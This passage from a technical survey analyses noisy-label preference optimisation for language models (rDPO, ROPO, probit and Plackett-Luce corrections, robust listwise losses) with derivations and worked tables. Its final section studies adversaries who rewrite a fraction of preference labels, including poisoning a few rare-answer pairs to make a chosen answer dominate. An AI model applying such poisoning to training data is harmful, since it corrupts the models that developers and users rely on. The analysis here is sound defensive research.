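At ε = 0.4, the sigmoid loss outperforms DPO by 2.5 points on HH and 5.2 on UltraFeedback. About half of that lead is present without added flips, and that half may reflect errors in the original labels or a loss better suited to the fixed settings (β = 0.1 and one learning rate for all methods). The scores are averages over ten answer-generation seeds, and the description includes no repeated training runs.

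The rDPO row may not test the correction, because the appendix's formula for rDPO adds the second loss term instead of subtracting it, which makes the loss a rescaled cDPO. The plus sign may be only a misprint. The cDPO formula just above it has its two weights swapped and would train the model towards the rejected answers at ε = 0, yet cDPO scored as well as DPO there, which suggests that the experiment did not use the formula as printed. The code would show which rDPO formula the experiment used.

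### ROPO's mixed loss

Liang and colleagues arrive at the sigmoid loss from another direction. They want a gradient weight that falls when the policy strongly disagrees with a label, and the loss that has such a weight is a mixture:

l_ROPO(z) = 4α/(1 + α)² · [−log σ(z) + α σ(−z)].

The parameter α is at least 1, and the paper mostly uses 14, which gives the sigmoid term 14 times the weight of the DPO term. At that setting, the gradient weight is close to 1 at a margin of zero and falls to 0.31 at −4. The DPO term keeps it above 0.25 however negative the margin becomes, which avoids the vanishing gradients of the pure sigmoid loss.

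They claim noise tolerance for flip rates below one half, but their theorem covers the sigmoid term alone. It states that the best policy under that term predicts the more probable winner with certainty, with or without flips. The mixture inherits some of DPO's sensitivity. On the pair with p = 0.9 and α = 14, setting the average gradient to zero gives these fits:

| Flip rate ε | Margin fitted by DPO | Margin fitted by ROPO's loss |
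|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 4.79 |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 3.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.78 |

ROPO's loss overstates the preference on clean labels. At a flip rate of ε = 0.4, it still predicts the right winner with probability 0.86, compared with 0.58 for DPO. It tolerates label noise better than DPO, but its minimiser still changes with the flip rate.

In an ablation with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the ROPO loss alone won 86.3% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model at 40% added flips, while DPO won 82.7%. Without added flips, the ROPO loss won 89.2% and DPO won 90.6%, but another group had trained that DPO model. Filtering out suspect pairs added 1.7 points at 40% added flips, less than half of the loss's gain over DPO.

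### The losses compared

The guarantees in the last column apply to random label flips. Every corrected loss in the table is unbiased, but only the logistic one has a proven finite-sample bound.

| Loss | Corrected form | Convex in z? | Bounded below? | Needs ε? | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO, reward models) | −log σ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε) | Yes | No | Yes | Parameter error for linear reward models and log-linear policies; sub-optimality gap for log-linear policies |
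| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1/[2(1 − 2ε)])² + constant | Yes | Yes | Not if β is tuned on clean data | Unbiasedness |
| Hinge (SLiC) | [(1 − ε)max(0, 1 − z) − ε max(0, 1 + z)]/(1 − 2ε) | No | No | Yes | Unbiasedness |
| Sigmoid, ramp (SymPO) | [l(z) − ε]/(1 − 2ε), same minimiser as l(z) | No | Yes | No | Same minimiser as on clean labels; improvement on the reference policy with unlimited data |
| Unhinged (SymPO) | 1 − z/(1 − 2ε), same ordering of policies as 1 − z | Yes | No | No | Same ordering of policies as on clean labels |
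| ROPO's mixture | None; used uncorrected | No, at α = 14 | Yes | No | Tolerance of the sigmoid term alone |

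## Replacing the logistic model with probit or another link

The error bounds for corrected losses so far rely on the logistic link of the Bradley-Terry model. Chowdhury and colleagues claim that similar bounds hold for the probit model and for many other links. The correction formula also applies to these models, but one step of their proof fails for probit at moderate flip rates.

### Judgement errors with a normal distribution

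Thurstone proposed the probit model in 1927. A judge perceives each answer's reward with a normally distributed error and picks the answer that seems better. The difference between two independent normal errors is also normal. If we choose the unit of reward so that this difference has variance 1, then

P(a beats b | x) = Φ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Bradley-Terry has the same structure with a different error distribution. As Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, explain, errors from a Gumbel distribution give the Plackett-Luce model, which reduces to Bradley-Terry for two answers. With normal errors, the probabilities for choices among several answers have no closed form, which makes probit awkward for rankings.

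| Preference probability | Reward difference, Bradley-Terry | Reward difference, probit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.33 | 2.0 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.09 | 2.2 |

The ratio of the Bradley-Terry reward gap to the probit gap rises as the preference gets stronger, because the normal distribution has thinner tails than the logistic. The two models therefore differ by more than their unit of reward. Suppose a beats b and b beats c with probability 0.99 each. Then c beats a about once in 9,800 votes under Bradley-Terry and once in 610,000 under probit.

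Probit DPO replaces σ with Φ, which gives the loss −log Φ(z), where z is the margin. The derivation still works because probit also depends only on reward differences. The gradient weight becomes φ(z)/Φ(z), where φ is the normal density. At a margin of −4 this weight is 4.2, compared with 0.98 for the logistic loss, and it keeps growing as the margin falls. A flipped label on a pair that the policy ranks correctly and confidently therefore does more damage under probit.

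*Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) treats probit as label noise. The clean label is always the side with the higher score, and normally distributed error flips it less often as the difference in scores grows. Under the definitions used for rDPO, these flips are part of the choice model and do not count towards ε.

### What strong log-concavity guarantees on clean labels

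Chowdhury and colleagues write that their results extend to any link g that is strongly log-concave, meaning that

−d²/dz² log g(z) ≥ γ > 0

on a closed interval around zero. They name probit as an example and say that one can derive similar bounds for it, but they give no theorem or proof.

With l(z) = −log g(z), the condition says that l″(z) is at least γ. The interval has to cover every margin that the policy class allows, since the proof needs curvature everywhere between the learned policy and the optimal one. Probit satisfies the condition on any bounded interval. Writing m(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z), its curvature is

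l″(z) = m(z)[z + m(z)],

which is positive everywhere but falls from 0.64 at z = 0 to 0.013 at z = 3.

For clean labels, this condition is enough to bound the parameter error. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, consider d items with unknown quality scores and n comparisons chosen in advance. They assume that the link is strongly log-concave up to the largest possible score difference M. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), for any t ≥ 1, the squared error of the maximum-likelihood scores is then at most

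C · t · (ζ²/γ²) · d/n.

The error is measured on the compared pairs, much as ‖·‖_Σ̂ measures it for policies. ζ is the link's steepest slope divided by g(M)(1 − g(M)). For probit, ζ²/γ² is about 65 at M = 1 and 25,000 at M = 2, so a wide range of preferences weakens the guarantee here too. Shah and colleagues also prove that no estimator can improve on the order d/n, and in their probit simulations the squared error fell in proportion to 1/n. An earlier paper, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), notes that maximum-likelihood fitting is a convex problem for probit as well as for Bradley-Terry.

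The labels in Shah and colleagues' theorem contain no flips. The theorem uses the loss −log g, so every label contributes a curvature of at least γ, whichever item won. The corrected loss subtracts a multiple of l(−z), which can remove this curvature.

### Where the rDPO proof fails

The rDPO proof starts from a gradient that averages to zero at the true parameters. This holds for any smooth link. If the first answer's true margin is z, it wins with probability p = g(z), and the average slope of the clean loss is

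−p · g′(z)/g(z) + (1 − p) · g′(−z)/g(−z) = −g′(z) + g′(z) = 0,

because g(−z) = 1 − p and g′(−z) = g′(z). The correction preserves the average loss, so its average slope is also zero.

The proof then needs a minimum curvature. The second derivative of the corrected loss is

l̂″(z) = [(1 − ε) l″(z) − ε l″(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

The second derivative of the logistic loss does not depend on the recorded label, which Chowdhury and colleagues derive from the identity σ″ = σ′(1 − 2σ). Up to a change of scale, the logistic link is the only one with this property, because if l″(z) = l″(−z) at every z, the log-odds log[g(z)/g(−z)] must be a straight line through zero.

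With any other link, the curvature depends on which answer the label favours. It is positive at z only if (1 − ε) l″(z) exceeds ε l″(−z), or equivalently if

ε < l″(z) / [l″(z) + l″(−z)].

For probit at z = 1, m(1) = 0.242/0.841 = 0.288 and m(−1) = 0.242/0.159 = 1.525. This gives l″(1) = 0.288 × 1.288 = 0.370 and l″(−1) = 1.525 × 0.525 = 0.801. The largest permitted flip rate is then 0.370/1.171, or about 0.32. The same calculation gives the other rows. These values are calculated from the definitions and do not appear in the rDPO paper.

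| Margin z | Preference probability | l″(z) | l″(−z) | Curvature is positive for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.514 | 0.732 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.370 | 0.801 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.114 | 0.886 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.013 | 0.929 | 0.014 |

The negative curvature comes from labels that agree with a confident policy, and these labels are usually the majority. At ε = 0.2, the proof already fails for a policy class that allows margins of 2.

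Within that range the proof still works, but the bound worsens faster as ε grows. If the largest margin is 1, the smallest curvature (before dividing by 1 − 2ε) is 0.9 × 0.370 − 0.1 × 0.801 = 0.253 at ε = 0.1 and 0.136 at ε = 0.2. Multiplying the clean value by 1 − 2ε, as in the logistic case, would give 0.296 and 0.222. The probit error bound therefore becomes infinite at a flip rate of 0.32, compared with 0.5 under logistic scaling.

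The same curvature makes memorisation worse. For large z, l(−z) grows like z²/2, so the corrected probit loss on a confidently predicted label falls quadratically, whereas the rDPO loss falls linearly. At ε = 0.1, the gradient weight of the corrected probit loss drops from 1.00 at z = 0 to 0.36 at z = 2, then rises without limit. If we again assume that each training step moves a margin by its gradient weight, the margin after 100 steps is about 15 under rDPO and over 100,000 under corrected probit. Real training would hit a gradient limit or stop long before that, but limiting the margins matters more with this loss.

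### Three ways to look for a bound

The average corrected loss remains convex because it equals the average clean loss. For a pair whose first answer wins with probability p, the average curvature is p·l″(z) + (1 − p)·l″(−z), which is at least γ. Any negative curvature in the loss on a particular dataset is due to chance in the labels.

For a pair with a true margin of 2 and a label-flip rate of ε = 0.2, about 79% of the recorded labels favour the better answer. At the true margin, the corrected probit loss has a curvature of −0.14 for each of these labels and 1.14 for each of the others. The expected curvature is 0.13, the same as with clean labels, but the average over ten labels is negative about a third of the time. With 100 labels, this happens less than 1% of the time.

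This suggests proving that the curvature concentrates, meaning that it is close to its expected value for every policy in the class once n is large enough. For log-linear policies, this argument should recover an error of order √(d/n), provided n exceeds some minimum. The details of this proof strategy would need checking.

Uniform convergence requires no curvature in the sample. It bounds the difference between the average loss on the data and the expected loss for every policy in the class at once, typically by something of order √(d/n). The policy with the lowest loss on the data therefore has nearly the lowest expected loss. But the expected loss grows with the square of the distance from θ*, so this argument alone gives a parameter error of order (d/n)^(1/4). *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys the corresponding idea for classifiers, where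 random flips preserve the expected ordering of hypotheses and minimising the error on the sample still works. Either argument would cover only the exact minimiser of the corrected probit loss, and training may stop at a local minimum.

The noise-aware likelihood offers a third approach. It amounts to using a new link,

g_ε(z) = ε + (1 − 2ε)Φ(z),

which also satisfies g_ε(z) = 1 − g_ε(−z). The theorem by Shah and colleagues therefore applies directly to flipped comparisons wherever g_ε is strongly log-concave. Unfortunately that range is small. The condition holds for margins up to 1 only if ε is below about 0.07, and for margins up to 2 only if ε is below about 0.004.

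At higher flip rates the negative log-likelihood may not be convex, but estimation can still work. *Convex and Non-Convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2019) studies logistic regression with known flip rates that may differ between the two classes. It shows that, with a fixed number of features and enough data, the negative log-likelihood has at most one stationary point with high probability, so an algorithm that finds a local minimum has found the right one. The likelihood estimator also has a smaller asymptotic variance than the estimator from the convex corrected loss. These theorems are for the logistic link, and extending them to probit would require a new proof that there is at most one stationary point.

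The efficiency gap can be larger for probit than for the logistic model. The corrected probit loss weights each pair's error by φ(z)/[Φ(z)Φ(−z)], which increases with margin size. This weighting works poorly when labels flip, because most votes for the worse answer on clear pairs are flips. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a single parameter scales all margins, with half of the true margins at 0.5 and half at 2. The corrected probit loss then needs about 1.8 times as many pairs as the noise-aware likelihood for the same precision. In a comparable logistic example with margins of 0.8 and 3.2, the factor is about 1.5.

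### A convex loss for the probit model

A different loss avoids the curvature problem while keeping the probit choice model. Take

l(z) = φ(z) − zΦ(−z).

The loss l(z) has slope −Φ(−z) and second derivative φ(z), which is the same at z and −z. Like the logistic loss, it satisfies l(−z) = l(z) + z, so the corrected version is l(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε), with gradient weight Φ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε). This is the rDPO weight with Φ in place of σ. Learning theorists call a loss built from a link in this way a matching loss.

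For log-linear policies, every step in the proof of the rDPO parameter bound works with this loss. The average gradient at θ* is zero because the fitted probability Φ(z) equals p there. Each label's contribution to the gradient is bounded, and the curvature is at least φ(M), where M is the largest margin. The bound keeps its factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), with φ(M) replacing γ. The second theorem, which converts parameter error into a sub-optimality gap, does not depend on the choice model. So a bound of the kind Chowdhury and colleagues claim holds under probit with this loss, but not with the corrected −log Φ(z).

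The same construction works for any smooth, strictly increasing link, even if it is not log-concave. In the one-parameter example, it needs about 1.6 times as many pairs as the noise-aware likelihood at ε = 0.2. With clean labels, it needs only 3% more pairs than maximum likelihood.

### When the link itself is wrong

If judges follow a probit model but a developer trains with logistic DPO, a pair with p = 0.9 has a fitted margin of 2.20 and a true reward difference of 1.28. Rescaling β removes only most of this discrepancy, because the ratio between the margins under the two links varies with the strength of the preference.

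A wrong link also creates conflicts between pairs. If a beats b and b beats c with probability 0.9 each, then a beats c with probability 0.995 under probit and 0.988 under Bradley-Terry. A logistic policy therefore cannot fit all three pairs exactly if the true link is probit. With the right ε and enough data, rDPO converges to the same approximate fit as DPO on clean labels.

The choice of link also affects the estimated flip rate, because the link and the flip rate together determine how often a clear winner loses. Suppose the labels in this example follow Bradley-Terry without any flips, and the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.988. A probit model with flips fits them perfectly with ε = 0.008, even though no labels were flipped. Song and colleagues warn of this problem in logistic regression, where the flip rates are identifiable only because of the assumed formula, and slight deviations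 from it can change the estimates a great deal.

A survey by Peri, Curry and colleagues (2021), in *PreferenceNet*, gives some evidence about the shape of human errors. They told 140 people that an advertising auction was fair if it showed each advertisement to two groups at equal rates. Each person then judged 30 scenarios, drawn from a set of 64 with known fairness scores. Errors were most common near the score of about 0.7 where judgements switched between fair and unfair. Probit described the errors well near that boundary, but further away people continued to make mistakes that the model said should disappear. Peri and colleagues added a minimum error rate of 0.15 to fit the data. (Their printed formula takes a minimum where it should take a maximum, but the text makes the intention clear.)

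Random flips on top of probit would produce a minimum error rate, since the error under g_ε approaches ε at large margins. A 15% flip rate would make the curvature of the corrected −log Φ(z) negative at margins above 1.8, where the preference probability is 0.96. But the survey asked about single scenarios and a supplied definition of fairness, so the figure may not apply to comparisons of written answers. Pooling the participants also makes it hard to distinguish random slips from consistent misunderstanding of the definition by a minority, whose errors would not be independent flips.

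## Correcting full rankings under the Plackett-Luce model

Some preference datasets rank several answers to a prompt instead of comparing two. UltraFeedback, for example, has four answers to each prompt. The correction formula extends to rankings, but it needs an assumption about how noise corrupts a whole ranking, and the proof of the rDPO error bound does not apply directly.

### A ranking as a series of choices

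In the Plackett-Luce model, an annotator ranks a list of answers by picking the best, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage, an answer's chance of winning is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Saha and Gopalan describe this as drawing winners without replacement.

Let s_i be β times the implicit reward of answer i. The loss for the ranking 1, 2, …, K is the negative log of its probability:

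L = Σ_j [log(exp s_j + … + exp s_K) − s_j], summed over j = 1, …, K.

Each term covers one choice among the remaining answers, and the last term is zero. With K = 2 this is the DPO loss, −log σ(s₁ − s₂). (Chowdhury and colleagues leave β out of their printed ranking loss, though it has to be there for the two to match.)

Under the Plackett-Luce model, the odds between two answers do not depend on which other answers are in the list, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Every pair within a ranking therefore follows the Bradley-Terry model. If answers a, b and c have rewards 2, 1 and 0, then a ranks above b with probability 0.73, whether or not c is in the list.

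A ranking carries more information than a single choice. Saha and Gopalan study a learner that repeatedly chooses k items to compare and tries to find one that is nearly the best. If the learner sees only the winner of each comparison, it needs about as many rounds as it would if it compared pairs. Seeing the top m items in order can reduce the number of rounds by a factor of about m. These results assume clean labels.

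### Correcting for uniformly random errors

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that noise replaces the true ranking with probability ε, and that each of the other N − 1 possible rankings is then equally likely. For a complete ranking of K items, N = K!. As with pairs, the "true" ranking is a random draw from the choice model, but ε is now the probability that the whole ranking is wrong.

The noise has a simpler equivalent description. With probability u = εN/(N − 1), someone discards the ranking and records a uniformly random one, which may happen to be the true one. If L̄ is the average loss over all N rankings, the noisy average of the uncorrected loss is

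(1 − u) L(true ranking) + u L̄.

Subtracting u L̄ and dividing by 1 − u recovers the clean loss. The corrected loss for a recorded ranking R is therefore

L̂(R) = [L(R) − u L̄] / (1 − u).

Writing out u and L̄ gives the formula in the rDPO paper:

L̂(R) = [(N − 1 − ε) L(R) − ε Σ L(R′)] / [(1 − ε)N − 1], where the sum runs over every ranking R′ other than R.

For N = 2, the weights are (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and −ε/(1 − 2ε), as in rDPO. In general, the correction requires ε < 1 − 1/N, because at ε = 1 − 1/N every ranking is equally likely to appear in the data, whatever the true ranking is.

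Three answers have six possible rankings. At ε = 0.2, the recorded ranking gets a weight of 4.8/3.8 = 1.263 and each of the other five gets −0.2/3.8 = −0.053. The table shows the result for a policy whose scores equal the rewards 2, 1 and 0. The last column gives the probability of recording each ranking when the true one is abc.

| Ranking | Plackett-Luce probability | Loss | Corrected loss | Probability of recording it |
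|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 0.486 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| bac | 0.216 | 1.53 | 1.28 | 0.04 |
| acb | 0.179 | 1.72 | 1.53 | 0.04 |
| cab | 0.066 | 2.72 | 2.85 | 0.04 |
| bca | 0.029 | 3.53 | 3.92 | 0.04 |
| cba | 0.024 | 3.72 | 4.16 | 0.04 |

Averaging the corrected losses with these probabilities gives 0.72, the clean loss for abc.

The same noise flips individual pairs less often than it changes the ranking. Three of the five wrong rankings reverse a given pair, so the flip rate for a pair is 0.2 × 3/5 = 0.12. For general N, the pair's flip rate is u/2, so the denominator 1 − u is the familiar 1 − 2ε with that rate in place of ε. However, the flips within one list are not independent, because a wrong ranking of three answers reverses 1.8 of the three pairs on average.

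### Avoiding the sum over K! rankings

The average L̄ covers 24 rankings for four answers and 3.6 million for ten. But the loss depends on a ranking only through the set of answers that remain at each stage. In a uniformly random ranking, the m remaining answers are equally likely to be any subset of size m, so

L̄ = −Σ_i s_i + Σ_m [average of log Σ_(i in S) exp s_i over all subsets S of size m].

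This requires 2^K − 1 logarithms, one for each non-empty subset. That is 15 for four answers and 1,023 for ten. The calculation uses only the K scores, so for lists of this length it takes very little compute compared with running the language model on every answer.

For longer lists, one can replace L̄ with the loss on a single ranking drawn uniformly at random. The corrected loss remains unbiased but has higher variance.

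The noise-aware likelihood avoids the sum. If the policy gives the recorded ranking a Plackett-Luce probability of P, the probability of recording that ranking is (1 − u)P + u/N, or 0.76P + 0.04 in the example. The loss is the negative logarithm of this recording probability. As with pairs, this loss has the right minimiser if the policy class contains the true preferences, but it isn't convex.

### When the errors are swaps of neighbours

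Uniform errors are convenient but not very plausible, because the uniform model makes every ranking error equally likely. An annotator who hesitates between the second and third answers may swap them, but is unlikely to put the worst answer first and the best last by accident.

Another noise model enters through its transition matrix T, whose entry T(R, R̃) is the probability of recording R̃ when the true ranking is R. The corrected losses have to satisfy

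Σ T(R, R̃) L̂(R̃) = L(R) for every R, summed over R̃.

The solution is the vector of losses multiplied by the inverse of T, as in Patrini and colleagues' backward correction. To compute it, T must be invertible and we must know all its entries. With four answers, T has 24 × 23 = 552 free entries. If errors depend only on positions in the ranking and not on the answers, the number of free entries falls to 23.

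For example, suppose that 20% of rankings of three answers contain an error, which is a swap of either the top two or the bottom two with equal probability. Inverting this matrix gives the following weights:

| Ranking | Weight for uniform errors | Weight for neighbour swaps |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded one | 1.263 | 1.291 |
| One swap away (two rankings) | −0.053 each | −0.164 each |
| Two swaps away (two rankings) | −0.053 each | 0.021 each |
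| The exact reverse | −0.053 | −0.005 |

Using the wrong matrix can be worse than not correcting at all. Take rewards of 2, 1 and 0 again, with neighbour swaps in 20% of the rankings. The top and bottom answers of a true ranking never trade places directly, but the uniform model gives every pair a flip rate of 0.12. Suppose a developer splits the rankings into pairs and fits each pair separately:

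| Pair | True margin | Fitted without correction | Fitted with the uniform correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| b over c | 1 | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| a over c | 2 | 1.74 | 3.22 |

The error grows with the share of wrong rankings. If every recorded ranking of four answers has one pair of neighbours swapped, five of the six pairs are still in the right order, but every ranking counts as wrong, so ε is 1. The uniform formula then gives the recorded ranking a weight of −22, and training would push the policy away from rankings that are mostly right.

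The Mallows model is a possible compromise. It makes the probability of an observed ranking proportional to q^D, where D is the number of pairs on which it disagrees with the true ranking and q lies between 0 and 1. Small errors are then the most common, and a single number determines the whole matrix. For three answers, the matrix is invertible for every q below 1. But the model is still too simple if near-ties cause most of the errors, because the chance of a swap then depends on how close the two answers are.

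### What the proofs cover

The calculation above proves that the corrected loss is unbiased under uniform errors. Chowdhury and colleagues state this property and expect it to help in learning a robust policy, but they don't give an error bound for rankings.

The pairwise proof requires the loss to have a minimum curvature, but the corrected ranking loss can curve downwards. Unlike a label on a pair, a recorded ranking of three answers affects the loss's curvature, because it determines which two answers are compared for second place.

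Suppose the policy gives c a 0.98 chance of coming first and a and b 0.01 each, but the recorded ranking puts a first. If a's score rises and b's falls by the same amount, the plain loss has a curvature of 0.030 in that direction, but the corrected loss at ε = 0.2 has a curvature of −0.074. The correction subtracts part of the loss for rankings that put c first. Once c is first, a and b are equally likely to come second under the policy, and the loss term for that choice contributes most of the negative curvature.

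As in the probit case, a proof might still work by showing that the loss's curvature on a large sample is close to its clean average. Like the rDPO loss, the corrected ranking loss has no lower bound.

For clean rankings, there are finite-sample results. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a reward that is linear in d known features. They compare maximising the full Plackett-Luce likelihood with splitting each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitting Bradley-Terry, which is how OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT. When the data cover all the features, the bounds on the parameter error from n rankings, with probability 1 − δ, are:

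- full likelihood: C K² √[(d + log(1/δ))/n] / γ_K, with γ_K = exp(−4LB);
- split pairs: C √[(d + log(1/δ))/n] / γ₂, with γ₂ = 1/(2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB)).

As before, L bounds the norm of the features and B bounds the norm of the parameters. The error is averaged over all pairs in the lists. For K = 4 and LB = 1, the first bound requires about 8,400 times as many rankings as the second, ignoring the constants C.

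Zhu and colleagues show that the full likelihood is asymptotically more efficient than splitting, and they consider the dependence on K in the first bound an artefact of their proof. For answers with equal rewards, the variance formulas imply that splitting needs about 4% more rankings when K = 3 and 6% more when K = 4, rising towards a third more for very long lists.

An accurate reward estimate on the compared answers does not guarantee a good policy either. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four answers in which picking the answer with the highest fitted reward leaves an expected gap of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. Their bounds on the gap therefore apply to a pessimistic policy, like the version of RLHF described earlier.

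*Learning Rich Rankings* (2023) extends the theory for uncorrupted rankings by bounding the error of full-likelihood estimation when each ranking orders the same n items. The main difficulty is that the set of items remaining at each stage is random, so the proof has to show that these sets vary enough to determine all the scores.

Splitting rankings into pairs also offers a way to prove a bound for noisy rankings. Under uniform errors, every pair flips at the same rate, u/2, so one can apply the rDPO loss to the pairs with that rate. The gradient and curvature steps of the rDPO proof still hold because each pair follows Bradley-Terry. The concentration step requires the rankings to be independent, but not the pairs within each ranking. Combining the rDPO and split-pairs proofs therefore gives the split-pairs bound with an extra factor of 1/(1 − u), or 1.32 in the example, up to constants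 that depend on K. The loss has only K(K − 1)/2 terms per ranking, but the method still requires uniform errors and a known ε.

Other results on noisy rankings address different problems. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) cites a proof that, under the Mallows model, on the order of log n independent full rankings are enough to estimate the true order of n items accurately. That requires many rankings of the same list, whereas preference datasets usually have one ranking per prompt. *CURATRON* (2024) recovers a ranking from a table of pairwise results that an adversary has partly altered.

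In a simulation in *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022), adding Gaussian noise to the Plackett-Luce probabilities made all three tested algorithms less accurate. The noise changes the choice model rather than individual labels, so the simulation tests robustness to a misspecified model more than it tests correction for flipped labels.

### Training against the worst ranking

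A developer who does not know the transition matrix can instead prepare for the worst one within some limit. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, let an adversary move up to a probability ρ from the recorded ranking to any others. The prompt and the list of answers stay fixed. The adversary does most damage by moving all of ρ to the ranking with the highest loss, so the robust loss is

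(1 − ρ) L(R) + ρ max L(R′), with the maximum over all rankings R′.

The worst ranking, meaning the one with the highest loss, lists the answers from the lowest current score to the highest, the reverse of the policy's own order. Sorting finds it in about K log K steps, without checking all K! rankings. If a higher-scoring answer comes just before a lower-scoring one, swapping them raises the loss, because the only remaining set that changes now contains the higher-scoring answer instead of the lower-scoring one. Repeating such swaps ends in ascending order. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the worst ranking is cba, and at ρ = 0.05 the robust loss of abc is 0.95 × 0.72 + 0.05 × 3.72 = 0.87.

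The robust loss adds the loss of another ranking, whereas the correction subtracts such losses, so the robust loss does not undo the effect of noise. For a pair, it equals the cDPO loss with ρ in place of ε when the policy agrees with the label, and the plain DPO loss when it disagrees. The earlier example pair has an observed win probability of 0.82. With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss fits a probability of 0.95 × 0.82 = 0.78, which gives a margin of 1.26, compared with 1.52 for DPO and a true value of 2.20.

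Wu and colleagues bound the number of samples needed for optimisation. For log-linear policies and fixed lists, the robust loss is convex, and stochastic subgradient descent comes within Δ of its minimum after on the order of 1/Δ² samples. When the current policy generates the lists, the loss is no longer convex. Training is then guaranteed only to find a nearly stationary point of a smoothed objective, with a sample bound that grows roughly like K⁶. Neither result bounds the gap in true reward, because the minimiser of the robust loss may be far from the best policy.

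Wu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback with two kinds of artificial error. A "near-tie" error swaps the two adjacent answers with the closest scores, and a "top-rank" error moves a lower-ranked answer to first place. The results below show Kendall's τ for Qwen3-8B on clean test rankings. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
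|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 40% with near-tie errors | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| 100% with near-tie errors | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| 40% with top-rank errors | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| 100% with top-rank errors | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

At ρ = 0.05 the robust loss beats plain Plackett-Luce in every noisy row, but by more than 0.01 only when every training ranking has a top-rank error. At ρ = 0.10 it does worse than plain Plackett-Luce throughout. The small differences may be chance, since the τ reported for the smaller Qwen3-0.6B on clean labels with ρ = 0.10 is 0.284 in the main results but 0.261 in an appendix. The comparison also leaves out the corrected ranking loss, so it does not show how that loss performs on either kind of error.

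In a second experiment, the policy generated its own answers and a reward model ranked them. With lists of four, GPT-4 preferred Qwen3-8B's answer to the dataset's chosen answer 28.9% of the time with the robust loss (ρ = 0.05) and 23.8% without it (ρ = 0). With pairs, the figures were 27.7% and 25.0%. The robust loss helped in both cases, and lists of four did better than pairs only when training used it.

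## Guarantees under adversarial labels and for general policy classes

The error bounds so far assume random flips at a known rate, and most cover only log-linear policies. If an adversary chooses which labels to change, the corrected loss is no longer unbiased. Bounds still exist, but they include an error term that more data does not remove. Other results extend beyond log-linear policies but need a different loss or measure of success.

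### A share α of adversarial labels

In their unified analysis, Zhou and colleagues let a strong adversary overwrite up to αn of the n labels. The learner still minimises the rDPO loss over log-linear policies. With features no longer than 1 and parameters no longer than B, the sub-optimality gap is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

C · B√κ · { √α/γ + √[(d + log(1/δ))/n] / [γ(1 − 2ε)] + βB√λ }.

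Here κ and γ mean the same as in the random-flip bound, and ε is the rate of any random flips that follow the adversary's changes. With λ of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor, every term except √α/γ shrinks like √(d/n).

If there are no random flips, ε is zero and the rDPO loss is the plain DPO loss. The bound therefore also covers plain DPO, and the correction does not help limit the adversary's damage. The correction removes the average effect of random flips, but an adversary's changes have no fixed average.

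The order √α comes from the gradient at the true parameters. Overwriting a label changes the gradient by at most x_i/n, where x_i is the difference in features between the pair's two responses. In the norm used in the proof, which magnifies directions the data rarely cover, αn such changes add up to at most √α.

An error of this size can occur when the intruder from the earlier table rewrites 1,000 of 10,000 labels on one topic. Suppose the topic has its own features, so the other 9,000 pairs carry no information about it. The fitted margins on the topic can then be wrong by some large amount M, which makes the root-mean-square error over all the pairs √α · M = √0.1 · M ≈ 0.32M. Doubling the dataset also doubles the number of labels the intruder may rewrite, so this error does not shrink.

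The loss in reward may be smaller than that. In this example the policy gives bad answers to only 10% of prompts, so the loss is of order α. Zhou and colleagues cite a lower bound of order α from offline reinforcement learning, where the learner sees rewards instead of preferences. Even there, the best known upper bound without uniform coverage is of order √α, and they leave the difference between the bounds as an open problem.

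Poor coverage makes an adversary much more dangerous. In the earlier example with three answers, only about 20 of 10,000 pairs contained the rare answer c. An adversary who can rewrite a fraction α = 0.002 of the labels can change all 20 and make c look like the best answer. With a small β, the policy would then give c almost every time. Here κ is about 250, so the √(κα) term in the bound is about 0.71 and the bound guarantees little.

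### Uniform coverage and the order α/ξ

Now suppose that the feature differences vary in every direction, with the smallest eigenvalue of their population covariance at least ξ. Once n ≥ 8 log(d/δ)/ξ, Zhou and colleagues bound the ordinary length of the parameter error by

C · { α/(γξ) + √[log(1/δ)/n] / [γξ(1 − 2ε)] }.

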